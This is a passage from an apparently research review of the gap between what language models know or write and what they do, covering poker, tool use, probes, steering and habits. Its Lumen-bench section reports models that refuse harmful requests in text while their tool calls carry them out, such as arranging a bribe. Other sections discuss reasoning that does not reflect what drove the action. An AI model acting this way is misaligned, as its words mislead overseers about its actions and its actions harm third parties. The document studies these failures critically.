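In a second, more informative experiment, Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, to add no caveats about the quality of its hand, and to raise even when the hand looked weak. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could therefore compare the two numbers and act on the result in many hands where it would otherwise have misapplied the rule. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still passive.

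Wang takes this as evidence that hedging language overrides the rule. But the new instructions both banned hedging and ordered a raise in the situations where Haiku had been calling, and either change could have produced the drop. In the logged hand, the remark about "marginal strength" comes after the decision, so it cannot have caused the word "call". The remark may describe something that did influence the decision, or Haiku may have produced it to fit a decision it had already written.

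In another of Wang's comparisons, the prompt conflicts with the reference, which makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that models ignore a rule they have been given. Haiku agreed with the reference 54.6% of the time when the prompt gave the rule but asked for no written reasoning, compared with 61.0% with the step-by-step prompt. The prompt without written reasoning told the model to "call or raise" whenever its equity was above the pot odds, but the reference accepts only a raise once the difference passes 0.05. An agent that called in the logged hand would have obeyed this prompt and still counted as wrong.

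### Judging that a tool is needed, and using it

Tool use also lets researchers separate knowing from doing, because they can ask a model whether a task needs a tool and then see whether it uses one. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on KAware, a benchmark of 1,076 tasks built for this purpose. Some tasks need tools, for example to fetch live data, while others, such as translation, need none. The rest are mixed, such as a question about the capital of France and today's weather there, where only the weather needs a tool.

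Each model saw every task under two prompts. Under the judging prompt, it only had to say which of the listed tools were essential, and it could not do the task. Under the acting prompt, it was given the task with the tools available, and the researchers recorded which ones it used. They then calculated a directional gap, which is the percentage of tasks on which the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage on which it judged wrongly but acted correctly.

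The best-known figures are for two versions of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. On tasks that need tools, the directional gap was 42.58 points for the version that answers directly and 1.96 points for the version that reasons first. The table gives the results as percentages of tasks and includes GPT-5 for comparison on tasks that need no tools.

| Tasks and model | Both right | Judged right, acted wrong | Judged wrong, acted right | Both wrong | Directional gap |
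|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools needed: Qwen3-235B, direct | 53.23 | 43.87 | 1.29 | 1.61 | +42.58 |
| Tools needed: Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 92.16 | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.18 | +1.96 |
| No tools needed: Qwen3-235B, direct | 6.28 | 1.76 | 38.94 | 53.02 | −37.18 |
| No tools needed: Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.77 | 19.85 | 13.57 | 61.81 | +6.28 |
| No tools needed: GPT-5 | 55.28 | 38.94 | 3.27 | 2.51 | +35.67 |

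The direct version of Qwen correctly judged whether it needed a tool on 97% of the tasks that required one, but on only 8% of those that did not. A model that always said it needed a tool would produce much the same pattern. So the 42.58-point gap is poor evidence that the model knew when it needed a tool and failed to act on that knowledge. It may have tended to answer "yes" to the judging prompt and, separately, to answer tasks without tools. When Li and colleagues added ten irrelevant tools to the list, models' judgments became less reliable, particularly on mixed tasks.

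The reasoning version of Qwen acted correctly on about 95% of the tasks that needed tools, against 55% for the direct version. But the two versions also had different training, so the comparison does not isolate what reasoning does at the moment of acting. Reasoning also does not close the gap in every model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had a directional gap of 44.51 points on the same tasks.

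On tasks that needed no tools, several reasoning models correctly judged that they didn't need one, then used one anyway. GPT-5 did this on 39% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did it on 42%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model better at recognizing when it needs a tool but doesn't restrain its tool use.

Some of these cases have a simpler explanation. The researchers ask the model to judge whether a tool is essential, but when they ask it to act, they don't tell it to avoid tools that aren't. A person who can add up a bill in their head may still use a calculator without acting against their own judgment. An unnecessary call takes time and money, but it needn't spoil the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning solved 96% of these tasks. To find a real conflict, the researchers would have to ask the model what it thinks it should do, given the time and money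 a call takes, and then let it act in the same conversation.

### Refusing in words while carrying out the request

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) studies the "say-do gap", in which a model's text refuses or objects to a harmful request but its tool call carries the request out. In one case, Qwen3-14B tried to arrange a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

The benchmark contains 108 clearly wrong requests that an employee might make at work, such as deleting evidence before a lawsuit or filtering out job applicants by sex. The team ran 30 models on these requests in five languages, with several kinds of social pressure and two sets of instructions, for 194,400 trials in total. Every model had the same 21 ordinary office tools in every trial. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the request, the model's final text and its tool calls, and classified whether the model had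 complied, shown a say-do gap, used the tool to report or prevent the harm, or done something unclear.

The models made 16,822 tool calls or sets of calls that had enough content to matter, and o4-mini found a say-do gap in 8.57% of them. That is about 1,440 cases, or 0.7% of all trials. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout together produced about half of these cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no such calls in response to the harmful requests, so the rate is undefined for them.

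The rate is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with 14 of the 21 say-do gaps o4-mini had marked. Adjusting for the errors in this sample raises the estimate to 12.89%, with a range of 4.89% to 24.08%. Two other models graded a sample of 607 responses and found say-do gaps at rates similar to o4-mini's, but the graders could all make the same mistakes. The human check covered only Portuguese, and the measured rate varied by language, from 3.19% in Spanish to 16.14% in Mandarin.

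The team replayed the harmful calls in a simulated company with invented staff, applicants and files, and 69% of the say-do cases changed something there. Someone who read only the model's text could have taken the refusal to mean that no harm had been done.

This is good evidence that a refusal in words does not guarantee a refusal in action, but weaker evidence that the model knew better before it acted. A session could include several rounds of tool calls and simulated results, and the grader read the text from the end of the session, so some models may have acted first and objected afterwards. A model can also voice a concern without deciding to refuse, in which case doing as it was asked does not necessarily go against its plan. When Llama 3.3 70B set up a filter for male applicants in Chinese, it warned that the action might be subject to legal restrictions, and o4-mini labelled this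 as compliance. A say-do gap matches the report's definition of a knowing-doing gap only if the model decides to refuse and then makes the harmful call.

### Did the written reasoning lead to the act?

Most of these studies treat what a model writes as evidence of what it knew or planned. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and it often doesn't. Wang cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models followed misleading cues in prompts without mentioning them in their reasoning. Wang's own 2026 results show that a researcher can also misread even a clear conclusion and then blame the model for the mismatch.

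Unfaithful text can hide a gap. Suppose training has given a poker model a habit of calling with most hands, and it then writes reasons for calling. Its reasoning and action will agree, so a grader like the one Dai and colleagues used will give it a 2. The model might still have the information that a raise was better, but comparing its text with its action would not reveal this.

DeepSeek-Reasoner's poker results could contain something similar. The model seldom broke the rule, but it often misjudged its equity, and about four-fifths of its larger errors were underestimates, which make a cautious decision look correct under the rule. DeepSeek may have misjudged its hands and then reasoned properly from the result, or it may have leaned towards caution first and written a low estimate to match. Its long reasoning comes before the labelled lines, in a separate field, so it could have settled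 on a decision before writing any of the numbers that Wang checked. In Haiku, the same caution would show up as a broken rule, because Haiku wrote the higher number and called anyway.

Unfaithful text can also look like a gap. A model may write a standard refusal because its training rewarded refusals, while other influences determine the tool call. The refusal and the call then conflict, but the refusal was never the model's plan. The same could be true when a model copies a rule from its prompt without using it.

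One way to test whether a model's written reasoning guides its action is to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whom Wang also cites, did this with models' answers by cutting the reasoning short, rewording it and inserting mistakes. In Wang's poker hand, a researcher could replace the equity of 0.42 with 0.10 before the model writes its decision. If the model still called, the number was probably not guiding its choice. If it folded, the number did matter, and it would be harder to explain away the call at 0.42 by saying that the model never used its written reasoning.

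The oldest of these experiments comes closest to such a test. When Akata and colleagues made GPT-4 write a prediction before its move, they changed the text it could draw on in choosing that move, and the move changed. This is better evidence that the written knowledge affected the move than any score for how well the two agree.

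## What happens inside a model between its reasoning and its action?

Researchers who look inside language models find that a model's action mostly follows its written reasoning, even when they replace that reasoning with text that is wrong for the situation. The same models often carry correct information in their activations that has little effect on what they do. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers need a model's weights to read or edit its activations.

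### How researchers look inside

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many examples and save the activations at a chosen point, such as the last word before the action. They label each example with the fact they want to detect, such as whether a door is open, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Then they test it on new examples. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example with an open door above a random example with a closed one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%.

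Even a high probe score does not show that the model uses the information, because a network that has just processed "the door is locked" carries traces of that sentence whether or not the next word depends on it. The probe can also work out part of the answer itself, because it is trained to find any combination of numbers that predicts the label. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) checked for this in a task with locked and unlocked files. Probes recovered a file's state with 79% accuracy in one model, but a classifier that saw only weighted word counts from the prompt reached 77%.

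Researchers can test which answer a model would give partway through its reasoning by forcing it to answer early. They cut the text off, add a phrase such as "the answer is", and read the probability of each option. Repeating this at many points shows how the choice develops. The added phrase also affects the result, because it forces an answer when the model might otherwise have kept weighing options.

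Researchers can test what a model's action depends on by replacing its reasoning with text written for a different situation, or by editing its activations directly. Steering adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations, and patching overwrites them with activations saved from another run. If the action changes, the edited part mattered. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

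### Splitting an agent's regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used all of these methods on one agent. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid drawn in text. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. Each prompt showed the whole grid and whether the agent held the key, so the model had all the information it needed to find the best move.

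The team estimated the model's beliefs with probes for the agent's position, the key and the door, which together give a probability for each possible state of the game. They estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would best explain them. If the agent usually moves up from a square, the method gives the square above it a higher value than the others nearby.

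In the bandit problems, regret compared an act with the true payoffs. Here it compares the act with these inferred values:

expected regret = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − E[V(s, act)]

V(s, a) is the value of the place where action a leads from state s, and E averages over the possible states, weighted by the probes' probabilities. Adding and subtracting maxₐ E[V(s, a)], the value of the best single action under those beliefs, splits the regret into two parts:

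R = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, act)]

I = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

R, which Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap, is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. I is the value of perfect information, meaning how much the agent would gain by learning the true state before choosing. In an invented example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up would be worth 3.95, and choosing after learning the state would be worth 5.34. R is therefore 1.48, I is 1.39, and the total regret is 2.87.

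The team calculated these quantities for the move the model made after reasoning and for the move it made when forced to answer before reasoning. The "new states" columns cover 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data.

| Measure | All, before | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
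| Value of information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret, R + I | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Uncertainty of the probes' estimate (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's action more consistent with its beliefs but doesn't make those beliefs more precise. But some of the fall in R may come from the probes. The position probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. When the probe is less accurate, its output averages over squares where different moves are best, so no single move stands out and R shrinks. Total regret is less affected by this problem, and it fell by only 4% on new states.

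The values are also rough estimates. With four moves to choose from, the value model predicted 29.2% of the language model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, so R includes a good deal of error from the value model's poor fit. Because the values are inferred from the language model's own choices, a bad habit that it learned in training and always followed would look like a preference and leave R near zero.

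Three decisions in the paper can be interpreted without this machinery. In each, the model moved into a wall, but when the team asked about the neighbouring squares, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked. These are good examples of a model that could recover the relevant fact and still acted badly. But the team picked them from a set of 13 decisions chosen mostly for their failures, so they don't show how often this happens. The team also asked the questions in separate runs, and the questions drew attention to the square that mattered, as the NetHack quiz drew attention to the danger of rotten food.

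### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and forced an early answer each time. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed again. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before committing, the model changed its preferred move six times on average. The probability it gave to its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

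In 752 of the 753 decisions where the model stated a clear final choice in its reasoning, the forced answer had settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in mathematics, logic and science questions, though the change was often sudden, whereas the grid agent's was gradual. Gemma 4 typically settled on an answer after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. When the team corrupted a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning before that point, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they corrupted a fifth of the numbers after it. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the second case the model could still read the intact first part.

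How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a second language model that tried to identify the first model's answer from its written reasoning. On questions that mostly need recall, the probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model improved together, which suggests that the first model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

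Some decisions form before the model writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) shows that a probe can predict, before a model's visible reasoning begins, whether it will call a tool, and that steering the activations at that point affects the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports the same for answers to questions, and finds that models steered to a wrong answer sometimes make up facts to support it. But *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision on whether to intervene was barely readable before it reasoned (AUROC 0.664, against 0.631 from the text alone) and almost perfectly readable afterwards (0.976).

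This makes it harder to infer a model's plan from its written reasoning. A model that has already settled on red may still write that yellow deserves another look. If it then presses red, a grader could record that it acted against its plan, even though the remark never influenced the choice.

### Editing the text and editing the activations

Adding one sentence to the grid agent's reasoning often changed its move. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off and added a sentence saying that, on a second look, the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

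They also paired the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the borrowed reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move for that grid.

Editing activations had much less effect. The edits targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a classifier could detect fairly well how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as steering in a random direction. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

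The contrast is weaker than it looks. The added sentence names a move, while the model could still draw on hundreds of earlier tokens after the activation edits. The classifier also measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model had chosen, so there was no strong reason to expect the edits to control the move. Okcu and colleagues limit their negative result to the layers and types of edit they tried. They also had no steering direction known to work on this model to test their method against. Such edits work well in other settings. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering switched eight models to a different tool in 56–78% of the pairs of tools tested.

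### Reasoning written for another history

The strongest evidence that a model's actions follow its written reasoning comes from Mouseli and Moayedi, who swapped reasoning between situations that differed in one fact. Their agents, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally the agents received a message that a file's lock had changed, without its new state, so they had to work out from the history whether the file was now locked.

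Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 test pairs when it used its own reasoning. When the researchers gave it reasoning written for a copy of the task in which that file was unlocked, it moved the file in 43 pairs, even though the prompt still said the file was locked. That is almost as many as the 45 pairs in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. With the reasoning held fixed, switching between the locked and unlocked histories made a difference in at most two pairs.

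The result also held for Qwen3-8B when the lock had changed since the start. In 122 such pairs, the model moved the locked file 4 times with its own reasoning and 39 times with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception, moving the locked file in 7 of 303 pairs with its own reasoning and in 12 with the swapped reasoning.

In a separate test, Qwen3-8B without reasoning broke the rule in 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file. A correct table of every lock, placed just before the command, reduced this only to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. Changing only the statements about the lock in a finished piece of reasoning changed the move in one pair. The model's action seems to depend more on what the text concludes it should do than on the facts the text lists. This fits Wang's poker results, where Claude Haiku 4.5 usually acted on its written decision, but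 that decision often did not follow from its own numbers.

Mouseli and Moayedi also used patching to compare the model's command with its answer to the question "is this file locked?", and found that the two depended on different parts of the prompt. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that test knowledge with a separate question, since the answer and the action may draw on different information even when the history is the same.

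### A probe that finds hazards the model misses

The widest reported gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model does comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. A probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper reports the difference between these two figures as a gap of 53 percentage points.

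Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't work, because they measure different things. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, without setting a cut-off. The 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one cut-off, the point where the model's advice sounds urgent. A model could rank nearly every hazard above nearly every harmless case and still flag fewer than half of the hazards, if it gave urgent advice only in the most extreme cases.

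Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly, and the model's answers were right in 70% (281 of 400). The gap is still large, but some of it comes from the scoring. The team searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice worded differently, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the share of hazards caught from 45.1% to 72.9%.

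The probe may also have had an easier task. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and 66% of these were hazards. The other half were real messages, and only 6% of these were hazards. Someone who knew nothing about medicine but could tell the two sets apart would classify 80% of the cases correctly by calling every invented case a hazard and every real message safe. The probe already reached an AUROC of 96% at the network's earliest layer, before much processing, so differences in wording between the two sets probably helped it.

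Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards with four kinds of activation edit, one of them on a different model, Steerling-8B:

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts built into Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching towards correct detections, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
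| Steering towards correct detections, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing randomly chosen concepts in Steerling-8B worked about as well as changing the hazard-related ones. Even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The counts exclude new false alarms, which matter for any edit that pushes a model towards urgent advice.

In tool use, a probe can improve behaviour if a program acts on its predictions. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten tries without it. They trained one probe to predict this and another to predict whether the model would call the tool. Near the output, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations. When a program forced or blocked the call according to the first probe,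 mismatches between need and use fell by 35–77%. But this overrides the model's decision and doesn't show that the model had judged a tool necessary. The probe may only have detected that a sum was long, which makes failure more likely.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play simple two-option games, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. In about 95% of games, the models would have earned more by choosing the best reply to the beliefs a probe could read. Writing those beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but did not reliably raise their payoffs. It should have helped if the only problem was that the beliefs failed to reach the output, so the models seem to have had trouble working out the best reply from them.

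### Two competing processes, or one that reads imperfectly?

We can picture the gap as a contest between the part of the model that works out a plan and a trained habit that favors a familiar act and sometimes determines the output. Alternatively, a single process may predict the next word from everything before it, including the model's own reasoning, and sometimes give too little weight to the correct line in that reasoning.

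The results with swapped texts favour a single process, at least in models that reason in writing. A habit strong enough to override the model's own plan at the last moment should also have overridden the swapped-in reasoning. Yet the models usually acted on that reasoning, even when the prompt plainly contradicted it. They also show little sign of separately checking the text against the situation before acting.

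Habits still affect the outcome. Before any reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 in the decisions where it later moved right, compared with 0.14 each for "up" and "down" in the decisions where it later made those moves. Sobotka and colleagues found that models favoured certain answer letters whatever the payoffs. But a habit and a line of reasoning can both influence a single prediction, just as two competing lines of reasoning can, so a conflict between them does not require two sets of preferences.

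The closest thing to a change of preference occurs during the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues recorded 161 cases where the grid agent's preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, its answers about the nearby walls, the key and the door all stayed correct. It may have come to prefer a worse move while knowing the same facts. But those answers don't cover the route to the goal, so it may equally have miscounted the steps.

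The evidence for a competing habit is stronger in agents that act without reasoning. Of the 112 times Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files without reasoning, 106 involved a file that was last described as "locked" and whose status had not changed since. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the model about unchanged locks like these, it answered almost perfectly. A habit of moving files would explain why it still broke the rule, but so would a failure to connect "locked" with "do not move" when nothing in the text had linked them.

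## Where do the overriding habits come from, and does training remove them?

Training has made small models explore more and play better, but Schmied and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the knowing-doing gap on a model they had not trained further. It is also uncertain whether a model's tendencies towards familiar actions are habits. Psychologists have a strict test for habits, but nobody seems to have run it on a language model.

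### How psychologists test for a habit

In experimental psychology, a habit is a link between a cue and a response that forms through long training with rewards (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025). The cue triggers the response directly, whereas a goal-directed action depends on what the agent expects to get and how much it wants that now. The two look the same while the reward is worth having, so psychologists use the outcome-devaluation test, in which they make the reward worthless and see whether the behaviour continues.

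Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them another kind without requiring them to work for it. They then made one group averse to the lever's food by pairing it with illness, and made a control group averse to the other food in the same way. When they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered nothing, the rats averse to the lever's food pressed less than the control group.

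The lever had to be empty because, if it had still delivered food, the rats could have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to stop pressing. Without food, they had to combine what they already knew about what the lever used to produce and what that food was now worth to them. Their pressing was therefore goal-directed. But according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams found that rats trained far beyond the point of learning the task kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

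Long practice doesn't always turn actions into habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review, notes that in many studies actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people. The devaluation test for habits can also give false positives. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues that some apparent human habits came from weak devaluation, since a person who still wants the reward has good reason to keep working for it.

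### Why the test is hard to run on a language model

A rat still dislikes the devalued reward when it returns to the lever, but a language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone changes its weights or saves some text for it to read. Otherwise, devaluing a reward in one conversation has no effect on a test in another. The experimenter could announce the change in the test prompt, but then the model would read "red tokens are now worthless" just before it chose, and the test would partly measure instruction-following. The closest match to the rat experiment would use further training for both steps, first to build up the response and then to lower the value of the reward. The experimenter would also have to check that the model no longer chose that reward when it was freely available.

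Schulz and Scheuber (2026) also point out that a language model is trained on descriptions of how people behave, so it can produce a human-looking response by continuing the text it learned from. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, they audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or produce comparable states in them, and none ruled this out. They also found that researchers rarely produce a state in a language model through the results of its own actions, which is how the rats learned to press.

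The nearest existing experiment measures persistence. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose which of several nets to fill, and a better choice could appear while they were filling one. People tend to stick with their current goal long after it has stopped being the best one. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. When GPT-5 did switch, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as people did, so it could evidently tell which net was best. But the old goal still had some value even when another was better, so the result doesn't show that a cue was driving the choice.

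Until someone runs a devaluation test on a language model, "trained habit" can be used only in a weaker sense, for a response tendency that comes from training and that a familiar cue triggers whether or not it serves the current goal. Several such tendencies could make a model depart from its plan.

### Copying the most frequent action

The clearest example is the smallest Gemma model's tendency to repeat whichever button was most common in its history, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. To test for it, they wrote histories for a ten-button bandit, each starting with two to ten random presses and then repeating the last press up to 100 times. They then measured the probability the model gave each button.

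A choice was classed as "greedy" if its button had the best reward so far, "frequent" if its button was the most common in the history, and "other" if neither applied. A button that met both criteria counted as greedy, so every "frequent" choice went to a button with a worse record than another one in the history.

The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model made the frequent choice 96% of the time, and became more certain of it as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model made that choice only 14% of the time, and repetition made it less certain.

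The wording of the prompt may have encouraged copying. The instructions are to maximise reward, but the prompt ends with the question "What do you predict next?" After 50 rows of green, "green" is a reasonable prediction even though it is a poor choice. The team also seems to have measured the probabilities before the model wrote any reasoning, so the 96% describes its immediate response to the history. The wording can't be the whole cause, because the larger model mostly didn't copy when given the same kind of prompt.

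Unlike an overtrained rat, which has a lasting tendency to press one particular lever, the small Gemma model had no lasting tendency to choose green. It would have copied red just as readily from a history full of red. In Schulz and Scheuber's terms, the pull towards green is "in-context", because it disappears in a new conversation and only the tendency to copy is in the weights.

Schmied and colleagues suspect that this readiness comes from pretraining, because other models trained to imitate behaviour also tend to repeat their previous action. Their preprint gives only this explanation, but the conference version adds that small models may lack the ability to do better. Lack of ability must be part of the explanation, since the 27-billion-parameter model was pretrained too.

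### Habits of text

Copying doesn't explain why the larger model was greedy. It may have learned greediness from how people write about choices. People often explain what they chose and why it was good, but seldom record trying ten options to see what each was like. A network that has learned to continue such text may keep choosing an option that gave a good result. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Schmied and colleagues didn't examine Gemma's pretraining text.

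Familiar problems can also trigger habits that override the prompt. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the usual approach no longer worked. Reasoning models often used it anyway, even though the prompt clearly stated the change. Suppose a puzzle asks how to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds all three at once. The answer is a single trip, but a model may give the seven crossings that solve the original puzzle.

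Such an error is a knowing-doing gap only if the model concludes that one trip is enough and then answers seven. Jang and colleagues found that models sometimes noticed the altered condition but treated it as a mistake in the question, in which case they acted in line with their own judgment about what the questioner meant. Another model may never take in the words "all three at once", and so never work out the right answer.

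### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy by nature?

A different proposal puts the blame on step-by-step reasoning itself. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, model a reasoning agent as one that scores each available action on how good it looks now, and takes the one with the highest score:

choice in state s = the action a with the highest local score u(s, a)

They prove that such an agent can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose it scores action A above action B. We can then build an environment where A leads to nothing and B leads to a prize, and the agent will get nothing however large the prize is. Beam search, which keeps several candidate paths open, doesn't guarantee success either, because it can drop B at the first step, before it reaches the prize. Looking just one step ahead is enough in some environments where every purely local method fails.

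The team then had language models answer questions by following links through a database of facts. They built traps, links that looked promising but led away from the answer, and compared four ways of choosing which link to follow. One was their own method, FLARE, which simulates several possible futures, has a language model score them, and commits only to the next action.

| Method | Chose the trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
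|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When the team forced every method to take the right first step, the methods performed about equally well, so early mistakes caused most of the difference in performance.

The experiment shows that choosing by local scores is risky, but it assumes, rather than shows, that reasoning is greedy. A model could write out an action's later consequences before choosing it, and the formula would no longer describe that model. The trapped agents also don't seem to have known the right path and departed from it, because they had not looked far enough ahead to find it.

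Gemma's failure in the bandit test was different. UCB includes the value of exploring in each button's current score, so an agent that uses it only has to choose the highest score and never has to look ahead. Gemma had written an infinite score next to the untried buttons, so an agent that greedily chose the highest score would have pressed one of them.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters using RL. Each model played bandits from a pool of 512, 16 at a time, for 50 steps each. After 30,000 updates, they tested the models on bandits outside this pool.

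The smaller model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried at least once, rose by 12 percentage points with ten buttons and 13 with twenty. Coverage fell during the first 10,000 updates before rising, and at the end the model still left about half of the ten buttons untried. Its regret did fall, however, and on a film-recommendation task it improved from roughly random performance to about the level of a standard bandit algorithm.

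The paper contradicts itself about the 9-billion-parameter model. The main text says that training lowered the model's regret, but an appendix says that the untrained version did better in the same comparison. The appendix suggests that training made the model explore more, which may not improve its results within 50 steps. That could be right, but the paper gives coverage figures after training only for the smaller model.

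Training also weakened frequency bias in the smaller model. When the last press had been repeated no more than ten times, frequent choices fell from 70% to 35%. Choices of "other" buttons rose from 8% to 35%, so greedy choices rose only from about 22% to 30%. The model copied less, but these figures don't show whether it was exploring with a purpose or choosing more randomly. It still copied heavily after many repetitions, and over the whole test it made the frequent choice 67% of the time, down from 96%.

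Rewarding the model for exploring worked better. When Schmied and colleagues added a 1-point bonus during training each time the model pressed a button it had not yet tried in that game, coverage rose to 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary fine-tuning, and regret fell further. The bonus was large, since the average rewards of two buttons typically differed by about 1 point, and the model received it whether or not the information was useful. The model could have learned to explore when exploring helps, or it could have picked up a new habit of pressing anything untried. Its last press in each game would help to distinguish the two, because it can't use anything it learns from that press later in the game, but the paper doesn't report what the model did there.

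Training worked much better when the model could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model barely matched the model that was allowed to reason but had not been fine-tuned. Limits of 16 or 64 tokens per step also gave poor results. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens let the small model match the fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter one, and its responses grew longer during training. These results fit the experiments with swapped reasoning, in which the model's action mostly followed from the written reasoning.

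The team also trained the small model on tic-tac-toe, scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game (−0.95) to drawing on average (0). The prompt listed the legal moves. Without that list, the average against the random opponent reached only 0.45, so some of the model's difficulty was in working out which moves it could make.

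### Did training narrow the gap itself?

The paper's abstract says that RL fine-tuning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but none of these results measures that change. The 87% correct reasoning and the greedy actions that followed came from the 27-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the two smaller models, which it had left out of the UCB test. It also tried LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute, on the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models, but this didn't improve the models' decisions enough.

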